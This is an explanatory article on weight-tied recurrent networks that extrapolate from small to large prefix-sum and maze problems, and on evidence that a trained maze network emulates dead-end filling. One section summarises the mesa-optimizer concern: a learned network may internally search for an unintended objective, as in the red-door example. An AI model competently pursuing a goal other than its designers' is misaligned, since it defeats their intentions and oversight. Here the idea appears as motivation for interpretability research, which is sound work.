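# Repeated local update rules and global problem solving in recurrent networks

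## Local rules, repeated layers and the question of search

A weight-tied recurrent network repeatedly applies one block of layers to its own internal state, using the same parameters each time. Researchers have trained small networks of this kind to solve mazes, process strings of bits, pick chess moves and fill in Sudoku grids. Some of these networks also solve problems much larger than any in their training data, as long as the block runs for more rounds. In many of them the block is a local rule, meaning that one application changes the state at each position using only that position and its near neighbours.

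Such a rule is easy to write by hand. Suppose every open square of a maze carries a mark that is either on or off, and at first only the start square is on. The rule switches a square on if any open neighbour is on. As the rule repeats, the marks spread outward from the start, one step per round, until every reachable square is on and nothing changes. The mark on the goal square then shows whether a route exists, although each update used only neighbouring squares. Given enough rounds, the rule works on a maze of any size, and it never lists or compares routes.

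A trained network's rule comes from gradient descent, which adjusts the network's parameters bit by bit to reduce its errors. Because nobody writes the rule, researchers have to work out what rule the parameters implement. They then have to determine whether it is a general method for the problem, and whether repeating it amounts to search, which means finding a solution by considering alternatives and choosing among them by some criterion.

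### One block, applied many times

Most of the maze networks are convolutional. Their input is a picture, a grid of pixels with three colour values each. A convolutional layer computes new values for every pixel from a small window around it, usually three pixels by three. It multiplies the values in the window by fixed weights and adds up the results. Most layers then replace negative sums with zero. Without a non-linear step like this, a single linear operation could do the work of the whole stack of layers. The layer uses the same weights at every pixel, so a network made only of such layers accepts a picture of any size.

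An ordinary deep network, called feed-forward, passes its input through a fixed stack of layers, each with weights of its own. Weight tying replaces the middle of the stack with one block that runs repeatedly. The word "recurrent" more often refers to networks that read a sequence item by item, but here the whole problem is present from the start and the repetition takes the place of depth. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, write such a network as an iterated map:

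$$u_j = T(u_{j-1}, d) \quad \text{for } j = 1, \dots, K, \qquad \text{output} = P(u_K).$$

Here $d$ is the problem, for instance the picture of a maze, and $u_j$ is the state after $j$ iterations of the block $T$. The readout $P$ is a few more layers that turn the last state into an answer, such as whether each pixel lies on the path. Since $T$ has the same parameters at every step, the number of iterations $K$ can be chosen freely after training. $T$ also receives $d$ at every iteration, a feature called recall. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2022) introduced recall and paired it with a progressive loss, which trains the block to improve half-finished states.

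*The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) compared tied networks, which reuse the same weights across layers, with untied networks of equal effective depth, the number of layers that act in sequence, counting repeats. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a tied network with 12 million parameters classified images almost exactly as well at 15 layers as an untied one with 31 million. The two kinds also performed almost alike on mazes, at depths from 8 to 44 layers, when the training and test mazes were the same size. As far as ordinary accuracy goes, then, repeating layers can substitute for adding distinct ones while using fewer parameters, and a different test is needed to distinguish the two kinds of network.

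### The easy-to-hard test

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained networks on small problems with few iterations, froze the parameters, and then tested whether the networks could extrapolate, meaning solve larger problems when run for more iterations. In the maze experiment, they trained on 50,000 mazes of 9×9 squares and tested on 10,000 of 13×13, counting an answer as correct only if it matched the labelled path exactly.

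At an equal depth of 44 layers, the tied networks solved 29.7% of the larger mazes and the untied ones solved 22.5%. Extra iterations made more of a difference. Networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger mazes when run for 20 iterations and more than 70% when run for 25. An untied network cannot be extended in this way because it has no trained layers to add. Bansal and colleagues later trained a network only on 9×9 mazes, and it solved 74% of a set of 201×201 mazes. The test is still in use, and *DART* (2026) traces much of its difficulty to a severe imbalance between the valid and invalid solutions available to a network.

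However, a problem can be harder in two ways, which *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) argues should be distinguished. It may have a larger input, or it may have an input of the same size but need more rounds of work, like a Sudoku grid with more empty cells. Extra iterations provide those additional rounds, but success on larger inputs depends on whether the block works the same way at any input size. On a task of finding which nodes of a graph are reachable, the paper's networks handled longer paths in graphs of the trained size but showed no transfer to larger graphs. Larger mazes are harder in both ways, though convolutional networks have an advantage in handling the larger input because their weights do not depend on image size.

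### How far information can travel

Each layer's 3×3 window limits what a given number of iterations can do. The window contains a pixel and its eight neighbours, so information travels at most one pixel per layer in any direction, including diagonally, and at most $n$ pixels in $n$ layers.

In the maze network of Bansal and colleagues, one layer prepares the input. Each iteration then applies five: one that merges the maze picture into the state, and the four layers of the block proper. Three more layers form the readout. After $k$ iterations, an output pixel can therefore depend only on input pixels within

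$$1 + 5k + 3 = 5k + 4$$

pixels of it, horizontally and vertically. Feeding the maze in again at later iterations does not stretch this distance, because information that enters later passes through fewer layers. The formula agrees with the depths that Bansal and colleagues report, 10,004 layers for 2,000 iterations and 100,004 for 20,000. (Schwarzschild (2023), in *Deep Thinking Systems*, gives 10,000 iterations for the run with 100,004 layers, which does not fit.)

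In the images Schwarzschild describes, each maze square is two pixels by two and the maze has a black border three pixels wide, so an $n \times n$ maze makes an image $2n + 6$ pixels on a side. Five pixels per iteration is therefore two and a half squares. The maze itself is $2n$ pixels across, so its furthest pixels are $2n - 1$ apart, and every part of the maze can first affect every other at the smallest iteration $k$ for which $5k + 4 \geq 2n - 1$.

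| Maze | Pixels across, without border | Iterations before any part can affect any other |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9×9 | 18 | 3 |
| 59×59 | 118 | 23 |
| 201×201 | 402 | 80 |
| 801×801 | 1,602 | 320 |

Bansal and colleagues trained with at most 30 iterations, which gives a range of 154 pixels, or 77 squares. That is ample for a 9×9 maze, but large mazes, such as 201×201, require more iterations whatever the network's parameters. Two large mazes can be identical within 77 squares of a junction but differ farther away in a way that determines whether the junction is on the path. After 30 iterations, the network must give the same answer at that junction for both mazes.

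The bound gives only the minimum number of iterations. Bansal and colleagues used 2,000 on a 201×201 maze, 25 times the 80 in the table. Part of the reason may be that corridors wind. A rule that passes marks along corridors, like the hand-written one above, has to cover the length of the route even if the goal is close in a straight line. At two and a half squares per iteration, a route of 1,000 squares takes about 400 iterations. The longest possible route in a 9×9 maze has 49 squares and takes about 19 iterations, fewer than the 30 used in training.

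Range alone also does not explain why depth and repetition help. Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising beyond 20 layers, although by their count 8 layers span a 9×9 maze and 12 span a 13×13 one. Those counts fit a drawing in which each square is one pixel wide. If each square is two pixels wide, spanning the mazes takes 17 and 25 layers, so the argument holds for the small mazes but is weaker for the large ones. In a more convincing experiment, they spread the nine points of each window apart, which widens the range without adding layers. The tied network still improved with depth, solving 75% of small mazes at 8 layers and 95% at 20. In the bit-string experiments of Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, untied networks with the same range as tied ones extrapolated far worse. The repeated block must therefore do more at each step than carry information.

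### A general procedure, or habits that agree with one

A network that succeeds on the easy-to-hard test may have learned a general procedure, with more iterations executing more of its steps. Knutson and colleagues set a high standard for this, requiring that a network "learn a correct and interpretable algorithm that scales to harder problems". Alternatively, the network may have learned rules that give the same answers as a general procedure on the test problems, but possibly not on others. The standard maze data make this a real possibility because none of the mazes has a loop and every start square has exactly one open neighbour. A network could rely on either fact and still solve larger mazes of the same kind without error, which is why Knutson and colleagues varied both.

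A rise in accuracy with more iterations does not show which reading is correct. Viakhirev and colleagues propose four criteria for useful iterations: accuracy on harder problems keeps improving past the training depth; the network takes longer to settle on harder problems and settles on correct answers; the answer forms gradually; and the answer remains stable once formed. They add that a network could meet all four criteria without having learned any particular algorithm.

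Some tests of a network's internal workings also fail to distinguish orderly steps from a shortcut. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out that many trained networks reach a fixed point, a state that the block leaves unchanged. From then on, skipping an iteration has no effect, and successive iterations look alike by every measure, however the network got there. They trained 64 looped transformers whose accuracy on longer inputs ranged from zero to perfect. In all 50 that solved enough examples to measure, every solved example stayed solved when a single iteration was skipped.

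They therefore recorded when each position's answer first reached its final value. The task was to compute running products along a sequence, for instance the combined effect of the first $i$ rearrangements of four objects, for every $i$. In the networks that learned it, the solved part of the sequence grew by a constant number of positions per iteration. This number depended on how many iterations were used in training. Networks trained with as many iterations as positions solved one position per iteration, and those trained with half as many solved two. Transformers are not limited to a small window, since attention lets every position draw on every other in a single step, and untied transformers learn a faster parallel method on these tasks. Tying the weights was enough to make them learn the serial method instead. This is good evidence that a tied network can carry out a procedure step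 by step, but it does not show whether the steps involve weighing alternatives.

### Why it matters whether a network searches

The question comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through a network's possible parameters. If the network it finds is also an optimizer, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective.

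The definition concerns internal structure, not behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, as Hubinger and colleagues note, but only its designer performed a search. By the same reasoning, a network that outputs the shortest path through every maze need not be an optimizer. The hand-written marking rule is not one, since it scores no candidates. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger called optimization "notoriously difficult to define" and described the 2019 definition as mechanistic. Others define optimization differently, and the choice of definition strongly affects whether rules that keep revising a value at every square count as optimizers.

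Hubinger and colleagues see two dangers. A network may run a powerful search that nobody intended, and it may search for the wrong thing. They illustrate the second with an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward during training. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent with the second objective would navigate skilfully to the wrong place. A network that relies on habits rather than search may well fail in a new maze too, but it is less likely to fail by competently pursuing something else. This is the practical reason for wanting to know whether a network searches or relies on habits.

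Weight-tied networks are a natural place to look, because several of the conditions that Hubinger and colleagues expected to favour mesa-optimizers hold for them. Sharing weights pushes training towards short, general programs, and a state that persists between steps lets a network store intermediate results. They even argue that a general procedure for finding paths takes less to describe than the list of turns through one long maze, so that training on a single maze might produce a network that solves them all. A small model in the paper makes the case for varied problems. Let training have $P$ units of optimization power to spend on $N$ kinds of problem, each of which needs its own policy. If the finished network does $x$ units of work on each problem as it meets it, and building such a network costs $f(x)$, then each problem receives

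$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

As $N$ grows, the first term shrinks and doing the work at run time becomes the better option. Mazes fit this case well, since nearly every one has a different solution. But the model only describes when the work gets done. Its assumption that run-time work is optimization doesn't hold for the marking rule, which does all its work at run time without comparing anything.

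Hubinger and colleagues also assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, though they acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. If it is not necessary, a network could fail to meet their definition and still steer reliably towards a goal nobody chose.

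## Prefix sums: training one rule to be repeated

The simplest problem in the easy-to-hard test turns one string of bits into another of the same length. Each output bit gives the parity of the input bits up to and including its own position: 1 if an odd number of them are ones, 0 if an even number are. Running totals of this kind go by the name of prefix sums, and parity is the total modulo two. If $x_i$ is the $i$-th input bit and $y_i$ the $i$-th output bit, then

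$$y_1 = x_1, \qquad y_i = y_{i-1} \oplus x_i,$$

where $\oplus$ (exclusive or) gives 1 when its two arguments differ and 0 when they agree. This recurrence solves the task completely, so researchers can compare a trained network's behaviour with a rule they already have. The task also leaves no room for approximation, because changing one input bit reverses every output from that position to the end of the string.

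### A serial pass and a tree

An eight-bit string is enough to show two quite different ways of doing the computation.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Output | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A left-to-right pass copies the first bit. At each later position, it repeats the previous output if the input is 0 and flips it if the input is 1. After the first bit, this takes seven steps for an eight-bit string and 511 for a 512-bit string.

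A reduction tree works on the whole string at once. The first round combines neighbouring bits in pairs, giving 1, 0, 0 and 1. The second combines those results in pairs, giving 1 for the first four bits and 1 for the last four. The third combines those two into 0, the parity of the whole string and therefore the last output. The other outputs come from joining blocks already computed. Output 7, for instance, combines the first four bits (1), the fifth and sixth (0) and the seventh (1), which gives 0. Doubling the string's length adds only one level to the tree, so a tree for 512 bits has nine levels.

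A purely local network cannot use this because information moves only one position per layer. The top of a 512-bit tree joins two blocks whose ends lie 256 positions apart, so carrying a value across takes 256 layers, and this number grows in proportion to the length of the string. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the role of the window by spacing out the positions it covers. Networks with these wider windows could fit strings of $N$ bits with fewer than $N$ layers, which networks with ordinary windows cannot do.

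Gradient descent can find either method if the architecture supports it. *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (2026) reports 100% accuracy on a parity task for a network whose depth grows with the logarithm of the length. Ordinary recurrent networks, which read one bit at a time, also scored 100%, while three kinds of transformer scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

The serial method extends especially easily to longer strings because it stores only one bit. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained recurrent networks that read bits in order, and some stayed accurate on strings of 10,000 bits after training on short ones. They followed one network as it learned from every string of up to ten bits. It first developed a separate internal state for each training string, and then states began to merge. In all 103,460 merged pairs,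 the two strings required the same outputs for every continuation in the data. Once merging had left a finite set of states, the network's behaviour was determined for strings of any length. The architecture of these networks set the order of the steps, but a weight-tied convolutional network receives the whole string at once, so training has to produce the order as well as the rule.

### From 32 bits to 44

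Schwarzschild and colleagues trained their network on 10,000 random 32-bit strings and counted an answer as correct only if every bit was right. It had no recall and therefore no merging layer, so its range after $k$ iterations was $4k + 4$ positions instead of $5k + 4$. Nine iterations give a range of 40, just enough for the last output of a 40-bit string to depend on the first input.

At that depth, the tied networks solved 25% of 40-bit strings, while untied networks with the same number of layers solved 22%. At eleven iterations, the figures were 35% and 23%. The gap became large only when the tied networks ran for more iterations than in training, when they solved more than 90% of the longer strings. Untied networks with 132, 264 and 528 layers did not catch up. Their best results were 53% on 40-bit strings and 27% on 44-bit strings, and neither came from the deepest network.

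Two choices somewhat inflated the tied networks' results. Training was unstable, so Schwarzschild and colleagues kept only networks that ended with perfect accuracy on the training strings. They also ran each tied network for a range of iterations and scored its most confident output, so a correct answer could still count if later iterations changed it.

Outputs at successive iterations provide initial evidence about the network's procedure. In an example with a 40-bit string, the outputs settled in order from the start of the string to the end, finishing only in the eleventh and final iteration. Schwarzschild and colleagues note that this resembles a simple program that moves through the string in order. The architecture accounts for much of the resemblance, because an output far along the string cannot reliably be right before information from the first bit arrives. Any correct local procedure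 would therefore settle in roughly this order. The settled part advanced by an average of 3.6 positions per iteration, so the network was not processing one position at a time.

### Overthinking

Extra iterations often damaged a completed answer, though they should be harmless if the network has learned a general procedure. Bansal and colleagues tested a wider version of the 2021 network on 48-bit strings. Its accuracy peaked at 95% at iteration 42 and then fell as the block continued to run, which they named overthinking. This also happened on 24-bit strings, which are shorter than the training strings, so the problem's difficulty was not the cause.

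Viakhirev and colleagues give a simple condition under which an answer is safe. Let $\delta_t$ be the distance that the state moves at iteration $t$, and let $\mu$ be the distance it could move from its present position before the readout gave a different answer. If

$$\delta_t + \delta_{t+1} + \delta_{t+2} + \dots < \mu,$$

no number of further iterations can change the answer. If the sum is infinite, a long run of identical answers guarantees nothing. A state that drifts by the same small step each time may stay on the correct side of a boundary for a hundred iterations and cross it on the next. In one of their experiments a network whose state never came to rest went from solving every prefix-sum string to solving 65% as iterations were added.

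The 2021 design was vulnerable to this in two ways. The network received the input string only once, so after the first layer its state was the only record of the problem, and any distortion of that state accumulated. The loss was also computed only on the output after a fixed number of iterations, so training did not optimize how the network behaved on the next iteration.

### Recall

Recall deals with the missing record. Bansal and colleagues give the block the input $x$ along with the current state $\phi$ at every iteration:

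$$\phi_k = r([\phi_{k-1}, x]).$$

In the prefix-sum network each position has 400 state values, and recall adds a single number, the input bit.

The recurrence at the start of this section shows why such a small addition could matter. To compute $y_i$, a position needs its neighbour's running answer and its own bit $x_i$. The running answer may take hundreds of iterations to arrive, and without recall the block has to copy $x_i$ accurately at every iteration until then. Recall makes this copying unnecessary because the bit is always available. When Bansal and colleagues replaced the state with zeros after the first iteration, networks with recall still solved the strings, which confirmed that the state was expendable.

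Viakhirev and colleagues saw a similar dependence in a network that adds two 32-bit numbers. Their design fed in the input once per step and then again before each update. Removing only the second copy cut accuracy from 99% to 4% on problems of the trained difficulty. They report that without that copy the block became an identity map, which returns its state unchanged.

### The progressive loss

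The second remedy changes training so that the block must be useful at any stage of the computation. Bansal and colleagues set a maximum number of iterations $m$ (30 for prefix sums) and repeat the following steps for each batch of training strings.

1. Draw a random number $n$ between 0 and $m-1$, and a second number $k$ between 1 and $m-n$.
2. Run the block for $n$ iterations without tracking gradients. This produces a partly finished state, and the coming update treats that state as given.
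3. Run the block for $k$ more iterations, this time tracking gradients, and read out an answer. The progressive loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}}$ measures the error of this answer against the complete solution.
4. Separately, run all $m$ iterations from a fresh start and measure the error of that answer, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{max}}$.
5. Adjust the parameters to reduce the weighted sum
$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{max}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}}.$$

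Both errors are cross-entropies, which average $-\log p$ over positions, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct bit. For prefix sums, Bansal and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$, which leaves only the progressive term.

Because $n$ varies, the update cannot depend on behaviour that appears only at a particular iteration, such as the fifth. The block has to improve whatever state it receives, including states with errors. The procedure also rewards speed, though Bansal and colleagues say little about this. Every bit still wrong when a run stops adds to the loss, and with $m = 30$ the average run stops after fewer than 23 iterations.

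*NeuralSolver* (2024) notes that the method is computationally intensive and requires tuning $\alpha$, and describes a replacement, a "delta loss", that performed about as well.

### Strings of 512 bits

Bansal and colleagues trained each variant on 32 bits, then tested it on 48 and 512. The table gives the best average accuracy for each and the iteration at which it occurred.

| Network | 48 bits | 512 bits |
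| --- | --- | --- |
| Untied, depth of 30 iterations | 27.2% | 0% |
| Tied, neither remedy | 94.6% (42) | 0% |
| Tied, progressive loss only | 97.7% (27) | 11.3% (171) |
| Tied, recall only | 99.97% (46) | 96.2% (466) |
| Tied, both | 99.96% (26) | 97.1% (237) |

The untied network's zero accuracy is uninformative because its range of 124 positions makes success on 512 bits impossible. The tied networks had no such limit, and recall accounted for nearly all of their improvement in accuracy. The progressive loss mainly halved the number of iterations needed. With both recall and the progressive loss, accuracy had already passed 97% after about 200 iterations.

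Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the random starting point matters. When they always set $n = 0$, so that every run started from scratch and only its length varied, accuracy on 512 bits was 90.27%, against 97.12% with random $n$. The comparison is not decisive, because the 90.27% average has an uncertainty of about six points, and networks with recall but no progressive loss reached 96%.

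How fast is 200 iterations? The last output of a 512-bit string lies 511 positions from the first input. With recall the range is $5k + 4$, so

$$5k + 4 \geq 511 \quad \Rightarrow \quad k \geq 102.$$

The trained network therefore took about twice the minimum, covering some two and a half positions per iteration where the architecture allows five.

The training schedule may explain the slower pace. The looped transformers of Zhang and colleagues advanced at roughly the training length divided by the number of training iterations. Training on 32 bits with 30 iterations would give 1.07 positions per iteration, or 45 iterations for 48 bits and 480 for 512. The convolutional networks with recall but not the progressive loss reached their peak average accuracy at 46 and 466 iterations. Peak accuracy only roughly marks when the networks finish, and the formula comes from a different architecture,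 but the match is close at both lengths. This suggests that the networks learned to go about as fast as training required. If so, the progressive loss would produce a faster rule, because it penalizes unfinished answers at earlier stopping points.

Zhang and colleagues trained their transformers on the same 32-bit data. Two of the four runs solved at least 96% of 128-bit strings, but no run solved any 256-bit or 512-bit strings. They attribute the failures to attention, which exposes each position to interference from distant ones, whereas a convolution's small window blocks it. Locality rules out the tree's shortcut, but if they are right, it also protects the serial method on long strings.

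Even with both remedies, training did not always succeed. In *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024) trained 30 such networks with 32 channels instead of 400, and only two exceeded 90% on 512 bits. They traced the failures to layers that enlarge the state slightly at each iteration, which can make the numbers overflow after hundreds of iterations. In their version, the block always shrinks the distance between two different states by a factor just below one, and 28 of 30 networks exceeded 90%. The factor has to be close to one because otherwise the state would settle before information had crossed the string.

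### Flipping one bit

To see how the block arrives at its answers, Bansal and colleagues ran networks on 48-bit strings for 50 iterations, by which time the answers were correct. They then flipped one input bit, let the block continue from its current state, and counted the iterations until the output was correct for the new string.

In the eight-bit example, flipping the third bit leaves the first two outputs alone and reverses the other six. A rule that passes corrections to the right at a steady speed of $v$ positions per iteration should therefore need about

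$$\frac{N - i}{v}$$

iterations to recover from a flip at position $i$ in a string of $N$ bits. Bansal and colleagues found this pattern. Recovery time fell linearly with the position of the flipped bit, and flips near the end took the least time to repair.

The result suggests a rule that keeps the part of the answer that is still valid and revises the rest in order, since restarting the whole computation whenever the input changed would take equally long for every position. The network was never trained to start from a finished answer to a different string, because the progressive loss always resumes from partial work on the same string. It could recover only if the block kept comparing its state with the input, even after reaching an answer.

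The straight line is weaker evidence about the exact rule. Because of the window size, the last output cannot respond until the correction has had time to reach it, and that minimum delay is linear in the distance. A block that handles two or three bits together would also produce the same line as one that applies the recurrence bit by bit. This is also the least secure of the prefix-sum results. McLeish and Tran-Thanh (2023), in *[Re] End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, reproduced the paper's other main results identically, but had to write their own code for the perturbation tests, and their results on those tests did not exactly match the original ones.

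On either reading, the rule carries a running parity along the string and corrects it wherever it is inconsistent with the input. The answer to the left and the current input bit determine the only correct value at each position. At a maze junction, by contrast, several corridors lead away, and the nearby squares may not show which one reaches the goal.

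## Mazes: how the network comes to fill dead ends

In the maze task that Schwarzschild and colleagues introduced in 2021, each picture shows only the maze's layout, with walls in black, open squares in white, the start in green and the goal in red. The network has to label every pixel as on or off the path from start to goal.

How the mazes are made affects what a network can learn from them. A 9×9 maze begins as a five-by-five lattice of open squares with one closed square between each pair of neighbours. A program then opens just enough closed squares to connect the lattice without creating a loop. Knutson and colleagues identify the program as randomized depth-first search, which carves a corridor in random directions until it gets stuck, then backs up to the last place where it can branch off. Connecting the 25 lattice squares without a loop requires opening 24 more, so every 9×9 maze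 has 49 open squares. By the same count, a 201×201 maze has 20,401.

Mazes without loops are called perfect mazes, and exactly one route joins any two of their squares. The network therefore never has to compare route lengths. It only has to separate the squares on the single route from those on side branches. Each side branch contains at least two squares, a link and a lattice square.

### How far the accuracy carries

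Knutson and colleagues use the name DT-Net for the network that Bansal and colleagues trained on 9×9 mazes with both recall and the progressive loss. It keeps 128 state values at each pixel and has about 780,000 parameters. Its progressive loss has a weight of 0.01, compared with 1 for the prefix-sum networks. The table gives the best average accuracy that this network and its variants reached on larger mazes, and the iteration at which they reached it.

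| Network | 13×13 | 59×59 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untied, depth of 30 iterations | 38.2% | 0% |
| Tied, neither remedy | 85.6% (40) | 0% |
| Tied, progressive loss only | 86.1% (38) | 0% |
| Tied, recall only | 99.9% (94) | 82.7% (999) |
| Tied, both (DT-Net) | 99.9% (70) | 97.3% (984) |

Recall is again necessary on the largest mazes, and the progressive loss matters more than it did for prefix sums. Success on moderately larger mazes does not reliably predict success on much larger ones. Bansal and colleagues tried another loss that penalized errors more heavily at later iterations, and the resulting networks solved 93.8% of 33×33 mazes but none of the 59×59 ones.

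The averages slightly overstate the method's performance because they exclude the one in five networks with recall that failed to reach 99% accuracy on the training mazes. *NeuralSolver* reports a less selective comparison, in which ten networks trained with both remedies averaged 91% on 59×59 mazes, with a standard deviation of 27 points. Nine nearly perfect networks and one that solved about 13% of the mazes would produce those numbers. Training usually finds a rule that extends to large mazes, but sometimes the resulting network does very poorly on them.

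A good network is very reliable on perfect mazes. Knutson and colleagues ran one trained DT-Net for 3,000 iterations on 100 mazes at each of ten sizes from 9×9 to 99×99, and it solved all of them. Bansal and colleagues report a 74% success rate on 100 mazes of 201×201, but their scoring rejects an answer for a single wrong pixel among 166,464. Twenty of the 26 failures had exactly one wrong pixel, and none had more than seven. Each square covers four pixels and even the shortest side branch covers eight, so no failure left a whole side branch in the answer or sent the path down a wrong corridor. The errors look more like small mistakes in the readout. Bansal and colleagues also show one solved 801×801 maze, which demonstrates that the rule can work at that size but doesn't establish a success rate.

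### Dead-end filling

A simple local rule solves every perfect maze. Each round, it fills in every open square that has exactly one open neighbour, except the start and the goal. Filled squares count as walls from then on. When a round changes nothing, the squares still open are the path.

Take a small maze in which the path runs S–a–b–c–G, from the start S to the goal G. One side branch leaves the path at b and runs through d to a dead end at e. Another leaves at c and consists of the single square f. (The training mazes have no branches that short, but the rule treats them alike.)

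| Round | Squares filled | Squares still open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the first | none | S, a, b, c, G, d, e, f |
| 1 | e, f | S, a, b, c, G, d |
| 2 | d | S, a, b, c, G |
| 3 | none | S, a, b, c, G |

The rule never fills a square on the path between S and G, because each of those squares has two open neighbours on the path. It does eventually fill every side branch, because any branch that remains has a tip with only one open neighbour, and the next round fills that tip.

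A square on a side branch has to stay open until everything beyond it has gone. If $r(v)$ is the round in which the rule fills square $v$, then

$$r(v) = 1 + \max_{w} r(w),$$

where $w$ runs over the neighbours of $v$ that lie farther from the path, and the maximum counts as zero at a dead end. In the example, $r(e) = r(f) = 1$ and $r(d) = 2$. The number of rounds for the whole maze is the depth of its deepest side branch, measured in squares from the path to the farthest tip.

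The length of the path does not affect the number of rounds. If another 1,000 squares separated S from a, dead-end filling would still take two rounds, because the extra squares all have two open neighbours and never change. If the branch through d and e were 1,000 squares longer instead, dead-end filling would take 1,002 rounds.

A breadth-first wave spreads from S and writes on each square its distance from the start: 1 on a, 2 on b, 3 on c and d, and 4 on G, e and f. A second pass then recovers the path by following the decreasing numbers back from G. Unlike dead-end filling, this method is delayed by a longer path but not by a longer side branch. It also has to store a number or a direction at each square, whereas dead-end filling stores one bit. But the wave is more general. *Pathfinding Neural Cellular Automata* (2023), which builds known pathfinding algorithms out of neural-network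 layers, treats breadth-first search as the optimal method for shortest paths in grids of obstacles and empty tiles, which can contain several routes between the same two squares. Because a perfect maze has only one route between any two squares, training on perfect mazes doesn't reward the wave's added complexity.

The progressive loss is another reason to expect filling, because it stops runs at random points. If squares count as part of the path until the rule fills them, each round of filling removes some errors, so even a run stopped early improves the answer. A wave does not improve the answer until it has reached the goal and started back.

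Dead-end filling is also feasible within the network's limits. At two and a half squares per iteration, the network's 2,000 iterations on a 201×201 maze would be enough to fill a branch up to 5,000 squares deep, about a quarter of the maze's open squares.

### Reading the rule off the outputs

In February 2023, a researcher at FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation, looked for the rule by plotting the network's output as it developed. The researcher trained the network of Bansal and colleagues on 9×9 mazes, ran it on one 33×33 maze, and drew the readout after each of 40 iterations. Bright pixels were ones the network favoured as part of the path, and dark pixels were ones it favoured as off it. The analysis, published later, describes the sequence roughly as follows:

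1. Dead ends turn negative (dark), and the start and goal turn positive (bright).
2. Both kinds of paint spread along the corridors.
3. At a junction, the paint halts until it has arrived along every corridor but one.
4. If all the arriving paint is negative, the junction turns negative. If any of it is positive, the junction turns positive. The paint then continues into the remaining corridor.

On the small maze, S and G start positive, and e and f start negative. After one step, a and c are positive and d is negative. After another, b turns positive and the pattern is complete. The researcher recognised this as dead-end filling only later, when reading about maze-solving algorithms, so the description at least did not start from an expected answer.

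This differs slightly from the textbook rule, which only removes squares and leaves the path as whatever remains. Here the path also receives its own signal, which has to travel. With the extra 1,000 squares between S and a, positive paint from the two ends would need about 500 steps to meet, while textbook filling would still finish in two rounds. The two versions therefore predict different numbers of steps for mazes with short side branches and a very long path.

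The painted version also makes mistakes if followed literally. If the branch at b has five squares instead of two, positive paint reaches b from both a and c while negative paint is still coming up the branch. Paint has then arrived along every corridor but one, so by step 4 positive paint continues into the side branch and marks the branch's first square as part of the path. Adding a condition that positive paint stops where it arrives from two sides would prevent this. DT-Net hardly ever leaves stray squares in its answers, so if it uses positive paint, it must have some such condition that the rough description omits.

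One sequence of pictures from one network on one maze is weak evidence. The pictures show the network's readout rather than its state, and the order in which regions change is a visual impression. Many different correct local procedures would also darken the tips of dead ends early, because a tip can be recognised from the squares around it, while the first square of a long side branch cannot. The same difficulty arose with prefix sums.

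### Agreement on wrong answers

A stronger test compares the network with dead-end filling on mazes where the two could easily disagree. Perfect mazes are useless for this because each has only one right answer, which all accurate methods give. Knutson and colleagues therefore included mazes with loops. Dead-end filling fails on many of these because every square of a loop has at least two open neighbours, so the loop stays in the answer.

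They wrote their own implementation of dead-end filling, ran it on 143,000 mazes with varying sizes and numbers of loops, and compared its output with DT-Net's. The two outputs matched on 98.8% of the mazes, including some that both got wrong. General competence at mazes does not easily explain this agreement. A network using a breadth-first wave would not be expected to leave whole loops in its answers, and one that had simply failed on unfamiliar input would have been unlikely to make the same errors as dead-end filling.

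The criterion is demanding, and similar training does not guarantee a match as close as DT-Net's. PI-Net, which Anil and colleagues trained in 2022 to settle into the same state from any starting state, has the same number of parameters as DT-Net and learned from the same 9×9 mazes. Its answers often resembled those of dead-end filling with some stretches of path missing, and its agreement was low by the strict measure.

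All this holds for mazes whose start square has one open neighbour, as in the training data. When the start square has more than one, DT-Net fails on some mazes that dead-end filling solves. Knutson and colleagues therefore conclude only that the network has approximately learned the rule.

They say a network *emulates* an algorithm if its final outputs match the algorithm's. A stronger claim is that its intermediate states match the algorithm's intermediate steps, and the 98.8% figure does not test that claim.

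Dead-end filling makes the gap between the two especially wide, because the order of filling doesn't affect the result. A program could fill one dead end at a time, clear each branch before starting the next, or work on all of them at once. Each method leaves the largest set of squares in which every square other than the start and goal has at least two neighbours in the set. Matching outputs can show that DT-Net arrives at this set, including on mazes where the set is the wrong answer, but not which procedure it uses to get there.

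For the stronger kind of agreement, Knutson and colleagues point to "some evidence" in a 2023 paper by Schwarzschild, McLeish and colleagues, *Algorithm Design for Learned Algorithms*. Their own comparison covers only the outputs. The formula for $r(v)$ suggests a direct test, which is to record the iteration at which the output at each side-branch square turns dark for good and check whether squares with a higher $r(v)$ turn dark later. The test should not require an exact round-by-round match, since one iteration of DT-Net can cover more than one square. But the squares should still turn dark in the same order, and within a branch the delay should grow steadily with $r(v)$.

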